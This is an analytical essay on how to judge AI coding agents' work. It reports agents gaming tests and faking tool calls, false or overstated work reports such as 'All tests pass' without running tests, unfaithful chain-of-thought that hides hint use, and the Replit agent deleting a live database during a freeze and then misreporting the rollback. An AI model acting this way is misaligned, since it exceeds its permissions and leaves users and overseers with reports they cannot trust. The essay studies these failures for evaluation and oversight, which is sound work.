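Two studies of security seem to contradict each other. Kraishan found suspicious patterns, such as passwords written into the code, in 2.9 per cent of agents' pull requests and 4.6 per cent of human ones. Xia and Miller found that agents introduced 14 per cent more security warnings per line than people did, and 51 per cent more of the severe ones. Agents also added slightly more outside software packages with known vulnerabilities.

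Both results could be true. Kraishan counted pull requests with at least one problem, while Xia and Miller counted problems per line, using a different scanner on mostly later code. In Kraishan's data, 9.5 per cent of Claude Code's pull requests had a suspicious pattern, but the tool's median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans, so each typically had more code that could contain a mistake.

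Both studies used scanners, which match code against known patterns. A scanner can flag harmless code, and it will usually miss a fault in the program's own logic, such as a checkout that lets a customer apply the same voucher twice. To find such a fault, someone has to try to exploit the program. A team that wants to know whether an agent writes secure payment code should therefore have a tester attack the code, and not rely on a clean scan or on studies of agents from 2025.

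The most direct test of maintainability is to give people code and see how easily they can change it. A controlled experiment of this kind, cited by He and colleagues, found no penalty when developers took over code that others had written with AI. That code had human co-authors, so the result may not hold for changes that an agent makes alone. Xia and Miller report that a study of 807 open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor found a lasting rise in complexity and in warnings from code checkers. More complex code is often harder to change, but complexity is only an indirect measure of that difficulty. The experiment measured the difficulty directly, so it deserves more weight on the narrower question it tested.

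### From one kind of task to another

Agents' acceptance rates also vary with the kind of work. In Li and colleagues' data, projects accepted 88.6 per cent of Codex's changes to documentation, compared with 76.5 per cent of people's. Documentation made up 21.3 per cent of what Codex submitted but only 7.8 per cent of what people did. Excluding documentation lowers Codex's acceptance rate from 65.3 to about 59 per cent, while the human rate stays at about 77. Using Codex's overall rate to predict its results on bug fixes would have given too high an estimate. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a study of AIDev in which projects rejected 46.4 per cent of agents' bug fixes, so bug fixes seem to be hard for agents generally.

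An agent's record is a good guide to the next task only if its past work and the new task are alike in whatever affects success, including the model and harness, the code base, the type of change and the checks around it. Good work on an online shop's help pages shows that the agent can find its way around the shop's files and follow its conventions. Those skills will also help with the payment code, but the help pages give no evidence that the agent can write code that correctly handles a late reply from a bank.

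Bad conduct may carry over from one task to another more readily than skill does. If an agent has rigged the tests for a search function, the team has reason to doubt the passing tests for its payments code too, because it could use the same trick there. The inference is not certain, since different instructions might change the agent's behaviour, but it takes little effort to check.

The shop can collect evidence about payments directly by having people review every payment patch for a while, but it will need many patches. If the agent makes n comparable patches without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. After 30 clean patches the rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, and lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300. A shop that changes its payment code ten times a month would need two and a half years to collect 300. The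 company that He and colleagues studied saw three new frontier models released between September 2025 and February 2026, so the shop would probably have replaced its agent's model long before it finished counting.

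## Can people see what the agent did and why?

A software team rarely has a long track record for its current agent, so it has to judge each change partly by how the agent made it. Aleti and colleagues list explanation, traceability, auditability and reproducibility as things that help with this. Disclosing that an AI did the work also helps, because a reviewer who doesn't know an agent was involved won't ask for its records.

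People call all five "transparency", but each answers a different question. Take the delivery bug, where the shop wrongly charged for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros:

| Kind of transparency | Question about the fix | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Why is "greater than or equal to" right? | A stated reason that a reviewer can check, such as the shop's delivery terms |
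| Traceability | Which requirement led to this line? | Links from the issue to the pull request, the commit and the new test |
| Auditability | Which files did the agent open, and did the tests pass? | The action log and the test output |
| Reproducibility | Would the agent do the same again? | The model version, prompt, harness settings and original code |
| Disclosure | Did an AI write this? | A label on the commit |

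A team can have some of these without the others. If the commit has a label and a link to the issue but nobody kept the log, the team knows that an agent made the change and what it was for, but not whether the agent ran the tests.

Reproducibility is the hardest to get. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites evidence that a model's output can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, and that a model can change while its name stays the same. Saving the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will write the same patch again. The team can still rerun the tests on the saved patch, which is usually what a reviewer needs.

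### Why a full log is not an explanation

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions between developers and coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions. A log of that length for the delivery bug would show whether the agent opened the invoicing module, which holds a second copy of the delivery rule. If it did, the log wouldn't show why it left that copy unchanged. The agent may have treated the copy as unused code, or may have read it without that affecting what it did next.

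A log also shows a routine search as prominently as an important edit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies in which people found basic action logs cumbersome for checking an agent's work. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

The log is better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own description, provided that the agent can't edit the log, but sometimes it can. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

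### Does the stated reasoning match what produced the answer?

Since the log doesn't include the agent's reasons, a reviewer might ask the agent for them. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can also ask for an explanation afterwards. In both cases the model produces text that can be plausible without naming what led to the change. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. One sign of faithfulness is that the written reasoning was necessary, and *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts it as necessary only if altering it changes the answer.

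Researchers often test faithfulness with planted hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues.

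Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions, and found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, depending on the model. Models' explanations therefore cannot be called faithful or unfaithful in general. The rate also depended on the hint. When the user's opinion had swayed the models, they mentioned it in 53.9 per cent of cases. These figures are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

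By a keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler possibility is that short answers leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only a final message, such as a pull request description, will often miss the hint's influence.

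*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without artificial, planted hints. Models sometimes gave the same answer to two logically opposed questions, with a plausible argument each time. For example, a model might deny that river A is longer than river B, then deny that B is longer than A, citing different facts for each answer. At least one of those arguments poorly reflects how the model reached its answer.

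*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well. This is encouraging for programming, because difficult bugs often require a lot of reasoning. But cheating can remove that need, since an agent that finds the expected output in a hidden file doesn't have to work out how to fix the bug. According to Young, when Chen and colleagues' training led models to exploit hints more, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Newer models are not necessarily easier to follow. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

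However, a reviewer doesn't always need a faithful explanation. Suppose the agent writes that it changed the comparison because the shop's terms offer free delivery "on orders of 50 euros or more". The reviewer can read the terms, and if they do, the reason supports the patch even if it played no part in producing it. Melo wants agents to give reasons like this, along with any assumptions the developer has to confirm.

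The faithfulness of an agent's stated reasons matters more when someone wants to predict what the agent will do next. Even then, they can learn more by testing the agent under changed conditions than by reading its reasons.

### How accurate are agents' reports on their own work?

An agent's account of what it did is easier to check than its account of why, because the first can be compared with a log or a patch. Three studies in 2026 checked agents' accounts of what they did, with very different results. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared pull request descriptions with code changes in public projects. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked agents' reports in SWE-chat against session records. Smyth and colleagues had agents review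 collections of files and checked which files they had opened.

| Study | Sample | What counted as a fault | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 23,247 pull requests | The description was a very poor match for the change | 1.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | 435 work reports | At least one claim was false or went beyond the records | 37.2% |
| Smyth and colleagues | 1,140 test runs | The agent skipped a file and didn't disclose it | 54.6% |

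Gong and colleagues' figure is low partly because their measure is crude. It is based on whether the length of the description suits the size of the change, whether the file types it mentions are among those changed, and whether its wording suits the type of task. A description that says "fixed the delivery charge" could score well even if the patch fixes nothing. In a hand-labelled sample, the measure detected only 55 per cent of the badly mismatched descriptions. When people sorted 432 faulty descriptions by type, the largest group, 45.4 per cent, claimed changes the agent hadn't made.

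Projects accepted 28.3 per cent of the 406 pull requests whose descriptions matched the code changes very poorly, and 80.0 per cent of the rest. GitHub Copilot accounts for much of this gap, so projects may penalise inaccuracy less than these figures suggest. Copilot opened 234 of the 406, and projects accepted only 3.4 per cent of those. Many of the 406 may have been unfinished drafts, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62 and 82 per cent.

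Yang and colleagues set a much stricter standard, counting a report as faulty if it contained even one bad claim. The reports in their data contained almost six checkable claims on average, so most of a faulty report could be true. The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, and 69.3 per cent of these overstated what the work had achieved.

The agents in these cases had usually done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong branch, so the changes never reached the pull request the user wanted updated. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was an older one without the fix. The tests had passed and the service was healthy, but neither result supported the agent's claim.

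Sorting out such a claim took a median of three further user turns and under six minutes of recorded agent time. Both figures are modest, but they cover only the claims that users noticed and challenged. A user who accepts a false "Done" may not discover the problem until a customer complains.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied the same sessions and found that the average report referred to only about one action in eleven. A good summary has to leave out most of the log, so low coverage is not in itself a serious fault. Their method also limited coverage by matching each claim to at most one action. The median report made four claims, so a typical report could cover no more than 4 of 59 actions. Their individual examples are more worrying. In one, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running them.

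They also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. The way this was measured may explain part of the pattern, since a log that lacks common kinds of action will differ from both the plan and the report. Still, a developer who approved a plan has good reason to compare it with the log as well as the agent's report.

Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent saw a single line found nowhere else. Agents still failed to cover at least one file in 67.9 per cent of runs. In about half of those runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another quarter it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the planted faults, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents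 that covered every file.

The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the 54.6 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often it occurs in everyday work. They suspect that training rewards models for reports that look successful, but they didn't test this. OpenAI had blamed such rewards for false claims by its model o3, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

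A second program can catch many of these claims if it has the log. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims in their sample, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found only 60 per cent. The checker uses the researchers' own categories of error, so other teams will probably get somewhat worse results.

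### The Replit incident

The best-known false report by a coding agent dates from July 2025. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a software development platform, when he announced that it had deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", and the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

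The deletion is well established. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on 20 July that the agent had "deleted data from the production database", and called this unacceptable. Lemkin said in a post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the database and couldn't roll it back. But he added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

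Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because "it was wrong". Taken literally, this contradicts Masad, but Lemkin probably meant that the data was recoverable. He also thought the agent might have made up its answer about the rollback or not known about the recovery options. It is unclear from the public statements which happened, so it is safer to call the agent's account "false" than to call it "lying".

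The agent's explanation of its conduct has much less support. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked the agent why it had acted as it did, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked, it also rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. A model can produce a plausible motive whether or not it describes the cause. The agent had also just been wrong about the rollback, which was far easier to check than its motive.

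Masad's remedies suggest a more useful explanation, that the freeze was an instruction to the agent with no technical barrier to enforce it. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and started work on a mode in which users can plan without the agent changing anything. NDTV quotes Masad's promise of a refund and a postmortem to establish what had happened. The log of the agent's commands would help the postmortem more than the agent's apologies.

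The Stack said the affair appeared to be "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup" and criticised Lemkin for accepting the agent's statement about the rollback. Its assessment is fair about the lasting damage but not about the agent, because people who build software by chatting with an agent will naturally ask it what to do when something breaks. They need a source of information that doesn't depend on the agent. Replit's *Data recovery* page now describes how to restore both development and live databases.

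### Should developers disclose that an AI wrote the code?

Lemkin knew that he was dealing with an agent, but someone who reviews a commit or takes over the code a year later may not know that an agent wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Code adds a line to its commits by default that names Claude as a co-author, but users can turn this off in the settings. A developer can also copy an agent's code into her own commit, which won't have that line.

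A reviewer who knows that an agent wrote a change can look for the faults that agents tend to produce. Gong and colleagues suggest checking that the change isn't empty and that the description isn't too brief for the amount of code. If the shop learns after the merge that one model version mishandles late replies from banks, it can use the commit labels to find everything that version wrote.

Researchers also need labels to compare agents' code with people's. Suppose 4 per cent of agents' patches later need a fix, compared with 2 per cent of people's. If half the patches that researchers count as human come from unlabelled agents, the measured human rate will be 3 per cent, and the gap will appear to be half its true size. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 could all have this problem to some degree.

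The main objection to labeling agents' code is that reviewers should judge code on its merits. A label might lead them to reject good work, or to approve a patch because they assume the agent tested it. Projects accept fewer pull requests from agents than from people, but this doesn't show how large either effect is, because the code differs too. METR's blind review of patches doesn't measure these effects either, because its reviewers didn't know which patches came from agents.

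An experiment could measure how labelling a patch as an agent's work affects its review. It would give reviewers the same patches, label a random half of them, and compare how long reviewers spend and how many planted faults they find with and without the label. A higher rejection rate for labelled patches wouldn't by itself prove prejudice, because extra caution is reasonable when agents' patches fail more often, provided that it helps reviewers find the bad ones.

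A simple "written by AI" label will also become less informative as agents write more of the code. When nine in ten changes have one, as at the company He and colleagues studied, the label does little to help a reviewer decide where to look. It would be more useful to record the model version and whether a person had read the change. Tools can add the version automatically, so this would add little work.

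### Do people explain themselves any better?

Human developers also give poor explanations. A developer might say she chose a software library for its speed when she chose it because she had used it in her last job. Researchers were studying commit messages that didn't match the code long before agents began writing commit messages. None of the three studies of agents' reports applied the same test to people, so they don't show that agents are less accurate than human developers.

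Melo replies that a team can usually ask a human colleague why she made a change, which requirement it addresses and what risks remain. But developers can question agents too, and often get a correction. All the withdrawn claims that Yang and colleagues studied came from such exchanges. However, it is hard to tell whether the correction is right. Young cites research in which five AI assistants consistently shifted toward answers the user had suggested, so an agent may withdraw a true statement as readily as a false one. A developer can test for this by challenging a claim she knows is correct.

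A human engineer usually remembers something about why she made a change. Her colleagues can hold her to what she said, and they will notice if she gives one reason in March and another in May. An agent that starts a new session in May may have only the saved records of the March change. Its explanation is then an interpretation of those records, much like one a different agent could give.

A team can test why an agent did something by rerunning it from the same starting point, which it can't do with a person. Suppose the team suspects that a comment in the issue, "this only affects the checkout", led the agent to ignore the invoicing module. The team can restore the original code and run the agent 20 times with the comment and 20 times without. If the agent skips the module in 15 runs with the comment and 2 without it, the comment very probably made the difference, whatever reason the agent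 gives. But the team can do this only if it saved the prompt, the settings and the code, and if the vendor still offers the same version of the model.

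## Does the agent know and say what it does not know?

An accurate log shows a reviewer what an agent did, but not how likely the patch is to be wrong. To judge that, the reviewer needs the agent to admit what it doesn't know, which is part of what Aleti and colleagues call epistemic humility. Philosophers usually use the term "intellectual humility", and they disagree about what it is.

### Owning one's limitations

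*Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) defines intellectual humility as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Someone who owns a limitation believes she has it, admits it when appropriate, cares about it, and regrets it without becoming hostile. In one example, a new associate dean knows he is terrible at budgets but doesn't own the limitation, because he blames his staff or the recession when he overspends.

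On this account, arrogant people overlook their limitations, while servile people focus on them almost exclusively. *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility* (Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues, 2018) introduces a psychological scale based on this idea.

Whitcomb and colleagues argue that humility takes more than judging correctly how well founded one's beliefs are. A man might know that his opinions on current affairs have no basis and still proclaim them. Similarly, a model might contain some signal that separates its good patches from its bad ones, yet describe all of them as finished. An agent's words and actions therefore matter as well as what it can detect.

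It is doubtful that an agent could own a limitation in the full sense, because Whitcomb and colleagues require caring and regret, though not free will or moral responsibility. They also distinguish humility as a trait from humility as a virtue. A greedy manager who becomes humble only because his employees' ratings will win him a promotion has the trait but not the virtue, because he wants money and not knowledge. An agent that admits doubt because its training rewarded admissions resembles this manager, except that it may not care about anything. Whitcomb and colleagues are open to conceptions of virtue on which motives don't matter, and an agent might have the virtue in one of those senses.

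### Reliability scores instead of moral trustworthiness

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that AI doesn't need to be morally trustworthy as long as it communicates how reliable it is. Their main example is a tool that scores reports of child mistreatment from 1 to 20 to help staff decide which to investigate. Because a score may be wrong, staff need a way to tell good scores from bad ones. Making the tool moral wouldn't provide this, since even a morally perfect adviser can misjudge a case. A confidence level would help more, because a score of 18 with 80 per cent confidence calls for a different response from the same score with 20 per cent. Dorsch and Deroy would also add an explanation, including what would have changed the result.

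They think moral trust is useful mainly when there is no record to go on. For example, you might let your partner cut your hair for the first time because you know they will be careful. There is much less need for moral trust in a system that its makers have tested on many cases with known answers.

Dorsch and Deroy restrict their argument to systems trained on data with known right answers, and coding agents are a harder case. A software issue is often partly new, and several patches may be acceptable. If an agent meets a problem nobody anticipated, a tendency to say so would be valuable, but past scores may not show whether the agent has it. Dorsch and Deroy also treat the F1 score, which summarises a classifier's performance over a whole test set, as a measure of confidence. That score is the same for every case, but a reviewer wants to know how much confidence to place in a particular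 patch.

Their proposal is still a good starting point, because researchers can test what an agent communicates without deciding whether it is humble. The behaviour to test has four parts, illustrated here with the online shop's free-delivery rule.

| Behaviour | Example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | The agent gives a 70% probability that its fix is correct | Compare stated probabilities with results over many patches |
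| Asking | It asks whether the 50 euros counts before or after a voucher | Mix complete and incomplete requests, and count missed and needless questions |
| Declining or escalating | It leaves the invoicing module to someone who knows the tax rules | Measure success on the tasks it keeps |
| Stating assumptions and untested cases | It writes that it didn't test refunds | Check whether later faults occur in the cases it named |

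### How to score stated confidence

An agent's confidence is calibrated if, among all the patches to which it gives a probability p, a fraction p are correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives this definition along with the usual measure of error, the Brier score. This is the mean squared gap between the stated probability c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct patch and 0 for a faulty one:

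Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(c − y)²

A lower score is better. Suppose three agents each write 100 patches, of which 60 are correct. Agent A always reports 90 per cent confidence that its patch is correct, so each correct patch adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each faulty one adds 0.9² = 0.81. Its average score is (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.33.

| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Brier score |
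|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% for every patch | No | 0.33 |
| B | 60% for every patch | Yes | 0.24 |
| C | 90% for 50 patches (45 correct), 30% for the other 50 (15 correct) | Yes | 0.15 |

Agent B is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide which patches to check. Agent C is also calibrated, and 35 of the 40 faulty patches are in the half it marked as doubtful.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. It equals a base-rate term, here 0.24, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones. A's figure is off by 0.3, so its penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. Each of C's groups differs from the overall rate by 0.3, so its credit is also 0.09. The score is also "strictly proper", meaning an agent gets the best expected result only by stating the probability it believes.

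An agent can get a low Brier score just by giving its overall success rate as its confidence on every task, as B does. Researchers therefore also report a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the agent's Brier score to B's. It is zero for B and 0.375 for C. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses this score to evaluate recalibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to fit its past results. On two programming benchmarks, recalibration substantially reduced the Brier score but left very little skill, in effect turning an agent like A into one like B rather than C.

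### Agents' confidence in their own patches

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. After each model wrote a patch, a fresh copy of the same model read the patch and the code, without running the tests, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct.

| Model | Patches that passed | Average stated confidence | Brier score | Brier score for always stating the pass rate |
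|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The last column, calculated from the pass rates, is a slightly unfair comparison because the models didn't have those rates. But they were also bad at telling their correct patches from their faulty ones. Given one of each, a model rated the correct one higher 51 to 58 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50.

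Faulty tests probably explain part of the gap. OpenAI's engineers found that about a quarter of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks had problems that mostly hindered correct solutions, so some patches submitted with high confidence may have been good even though they failed the tests. But faulty tests can't easily explain the whole gap, because even if 25 more patches from each model were correct, the success rates would be 60, 47 and 52 per cent, still below the stated confidence.

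Reading a finished patch may in itself make a model more confident. Before one task involving a web browser's dark mode, a model estimated a 45 per cent chance of success because it might not find the right setting name. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82 per cent, but the patch failed. All three models predicted success slightly better before seeing a patch than after, though with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

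Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates of whether a patch was correct by prompting the reviewing model to look for bugs. In one case, the model's confidence in a one-line fix fell from 85 to 25 per cent when it found that a later function would drop the new field. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on faulty patches than on correct ones, although this too could be chance. For GPT, it fell equally on both, so the prompt lowered the model's confidence without helping it tell them apart. Average confidence was still 20 to 40 points too high, and each review cost 52 cents instead of 23.

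Agreement between models or between runs does not reliably show that they are right. When the three models estimated their chances of success in advance, they all predicted the same result on 87 per cent of tasks, but only 13 per cent of those shared predictions were right. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that coding agents often repeat the same wrong fix, so a team that runs an agent again and gets the same patch has learned little about whether the patch works.

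*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a more promising method, which estimates confidence from the outcomes of an agent's earlier tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the method scored between 0.775 and 0.846 across four models at ranking successes above failures, where 0.5 is guessing. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Kaddour and colleagues, who used different tasks. The method also needs past tasks with known outcomes, which a shop that rarely changes its payment code won't have. Still, the results support Dorsch and Deroy's emphasis on an agent's track record over its self-assessment.

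### Does the agent ask when a request is unclear?

Sometimes the agent is unsure what the user wants. *ClarEval* (2026) makes programming tasks ambiguous by leaving out the goal, removing a constraint or replacing a precise term with a vague one. "Free delivery on big orders" would be an example of the last.

An agent can detect some ambiguities in a request by writing several programs for it. *CONTRA* (2026) describes an earlier system, ClarifyGPT, that runs different candidate programs on the same inputs and asks a question when their results differ. For example, if a shop offers free delivery on orders over 50 euros, one program might waive the charge for a 52-euro basket with a 5-euro voucher and another might not. The agent would then need to ask whether the threshold applies before or after the voucher. The method would miss this ambiguity if every candidate made the same assumption.

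*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents ask for clarification when an issue is vague. A language model wrote a vaguer version of each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Agents received either the full or the vague version and could question a simulated user who had the full text. The prompts ranged from neutrally mentioning that the agent could ask questions to stressing that asking was critical to success.

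| Model and prompt | Vague issues with no question | Full issues with a needless question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 9% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, moderate | 9% | 95% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any of the three | 100% | 0% |

Asking questions helped a good deal. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required Claude Sonnet 4 to ask questions about vague issues, it reached 89 per cent of the success rate it had with full issues. The simulated user who answered was probably more patient than a real one, and the vague issues contained less technical detail than the ones people typically write.

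Needless questions matter more when most requests are clear. Suppose 20 of a team's 100 issues are incomplete. At the rates in the table, Sonnet 4 with the strong prompt would ask questions on about 16 of the incomplete issues and about 2 of the clear ones. Sonnet 3.5 with the moderate prompt would ask on about 18 of the incomplete issues, but also on about 19 of the clear ones. A developer who gets that many needless questions may stop reading the agent's questions carefully.

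The content of the questions matters too. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, using about four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, used six and learned only slightly more. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user might not know. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a newer benchmark in which the agent plays a freelancer working for a client, tells agents to inspect the materials before asking questions and not to start with a generic questionnaire.

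Newer models may still ask too few questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents on requests that left out some of the user's requirements. The agents were operating a computer for the user, which is a different job from programming. On information tasks, where most of the omissions were, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. No other model exceeded 5 per cent. Across the whole benchmark, the models asked 609 questions in total, of which only 24 per cent were about something the user had left out and 53 per cent were about something the user had already said.

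### Does it decline or hand the task over?

Asking the user doesn't help if they don't know the answer either, or if the task is beyond the agent. The agent should then decline the task or pass it to a person. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures how useful an agent's confidence is for this decision by calculating its success rate when it attempts only the half of the tasks it is most confident about. Agent C's success rate would rise from 60 to 90 per cent. Agent B's would be expected to stay at 60, because it has no basis for choosing between tasks.

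C would also give up 15 correct patches by declining. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a faulty patch is. If a correct patch scores 1 point, a faulty one loses k points and declining scores 0, the agent should submit a patch when its probability of being correct exceeds k/(1 + k). For k = 4, the threshold is 80 per cent. C would then score 45 − 20 = 25 points by submitting only its confident half, and −100 by submitting everything.

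On SWE-bench, k is zero, because a faulty patch scores no worse than no patch. C would get 60 points for submitting every patch and 45 for holding back the doubtful half. Choosing or training agents by such scores therefore favors submitting even doubtful patches.

In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, a rule that called a developer whenever an agent's confidence dropped during a task would have interrupted good work about as often as bad. They asked the agents for confidence estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Confidence fell in 97 per cent of Claude's runs and 71 per cent of GPT's, but it fell about as much in successful runs as in failures. Claude's fell slightly more in the runs that succeeded.

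Some evidence suggests that agents rarely decline on their own initiative, but it comes from question answering, not programming. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that no model declined to answer, even when it didn't know the answer. The scoring gave no credit for declining, so the models might have behaved differently if it had. Instructions can also help. On tasks that required the agent to act, *PersonaCUABench* found that agents asked a question, mostly to confirm, in 78 per cent of cases where the user wanted to review first, compared with 16 per cent where the user told them to act. For payment code, a team would do better to require approval than to rely on the agent to ask when it is unsure.

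### Stating assumptions and untested cases

If the agent goes ahead, it can still state its assumptions. Aleti and colleagues want developers to see an agent's assumptions and possible failure modes, and they use the term "epistemic verification" for checking whether the agent represents its own limits accurately. For the delivery rule, a useful note would be "I assumed the 50 euros counts before vouchers, and I didn't test refunds." The reviewer can settle the voucher question in a minute and decide whether the untested refunds matter.

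Untested cases deserve attention because agents' work often fails on them. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents to meet a requirement, then tested the built agents on cases the builders hadn't seen. The builders tended to fit their agents to the cases they could see, and those agents rarely met the requirement on the others.

An evaluation of an agent's notes on what it left untested should reward relevance as well as honesty. An agent could list 40 untested cases and be right that one would fail, but few reviewers would find the important one. Researchers could count how many later faults were in cases the agent had listed, and how many of the listed cases turned out to matter.

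### Hedging and giving in

A warning can protect the reputation of the agent or its vendor without helping the reviewer. Suppose an agent ends all 100 of its patch descriptions with "please review carefully before merging". The advice is sound, but because it is the same for every patch, the reviewer can't use it to identify the riskier ones. If a patch later breaks something, the warning also makes the failure look like the reviewer's fault.

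A team can check whether an agent's warnings are informative by comparing how often patches with and without them are faulty. Suppose the agent warns about 20 of 100 patches. If 12 of those 20 are faulty (60 per cent), compared with 28 of the other 80 (35 per cent), the warnings are worth reading. Even if its warnings are informative, the agent should not report "refunds not tested" when the refund tests take only a minute to run.

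An agent may also abandon a correct judgement because someone disagrees with it. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents judged whether a patch met each of its requirements, then received a mistaken complaint with no evidence. They reversed 12.2 per cent of their correct judgements that a requirement was met. The complaint lowered their confidence by about the same amount whether or not the code was right, so they were not responding sensibly to new information.

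The remedy was to have the agent record its claims before it received the complaint, and then to show it that record along with a rule for when to revise. With both, the agent reversed 1 judgement in 6,130, but neither the record nor the rule worked alone. A team using this method would also need to check that the agent still changes its judgement when a complaint is correct.

### Training that rewards confident answers

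Training can encourage overconfidence even if nobody intends it. If an agent gets 1 point for a patch that passes the tests and 0 otherwise, a patch with a 60 per cent chance of passing scores 0.6 on average, whether the agent honestly reports 60 per cent confidence or claims 99. If the people or models that grade its reports also prefer a confident tone, training rewards the agent for hiding its doubts.

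Developers can include calibration in the reward used to train an agent. Kaddour and colleagues cite 2025 work by Damani and colleagues that does this for language models. One simple version gives the agent one point for a correct patch and subtracts its Brier score, which is the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct patch, 0 for an incorrect one). An agent with a 60 per cent chance of success would then earn 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average by reporting 60 per cent confidence, but only 0.27 by reporting 90 per cent.

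The reward has to include a point for correctness, because an agent rewarded only for its Brier score could write a patch that was sure to fail, give it a 0 per cent chance of success, and get a perfect score.

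## Who answers for what the agent does?

Even an agent trained to state its doubts honestly can write a payment patch that charges customers twice. Someone still has to explain the failure, fix it and refund the customers.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a faulty patch, the forum could be a reviewer, a manager or a court, and each can impose different consequences.

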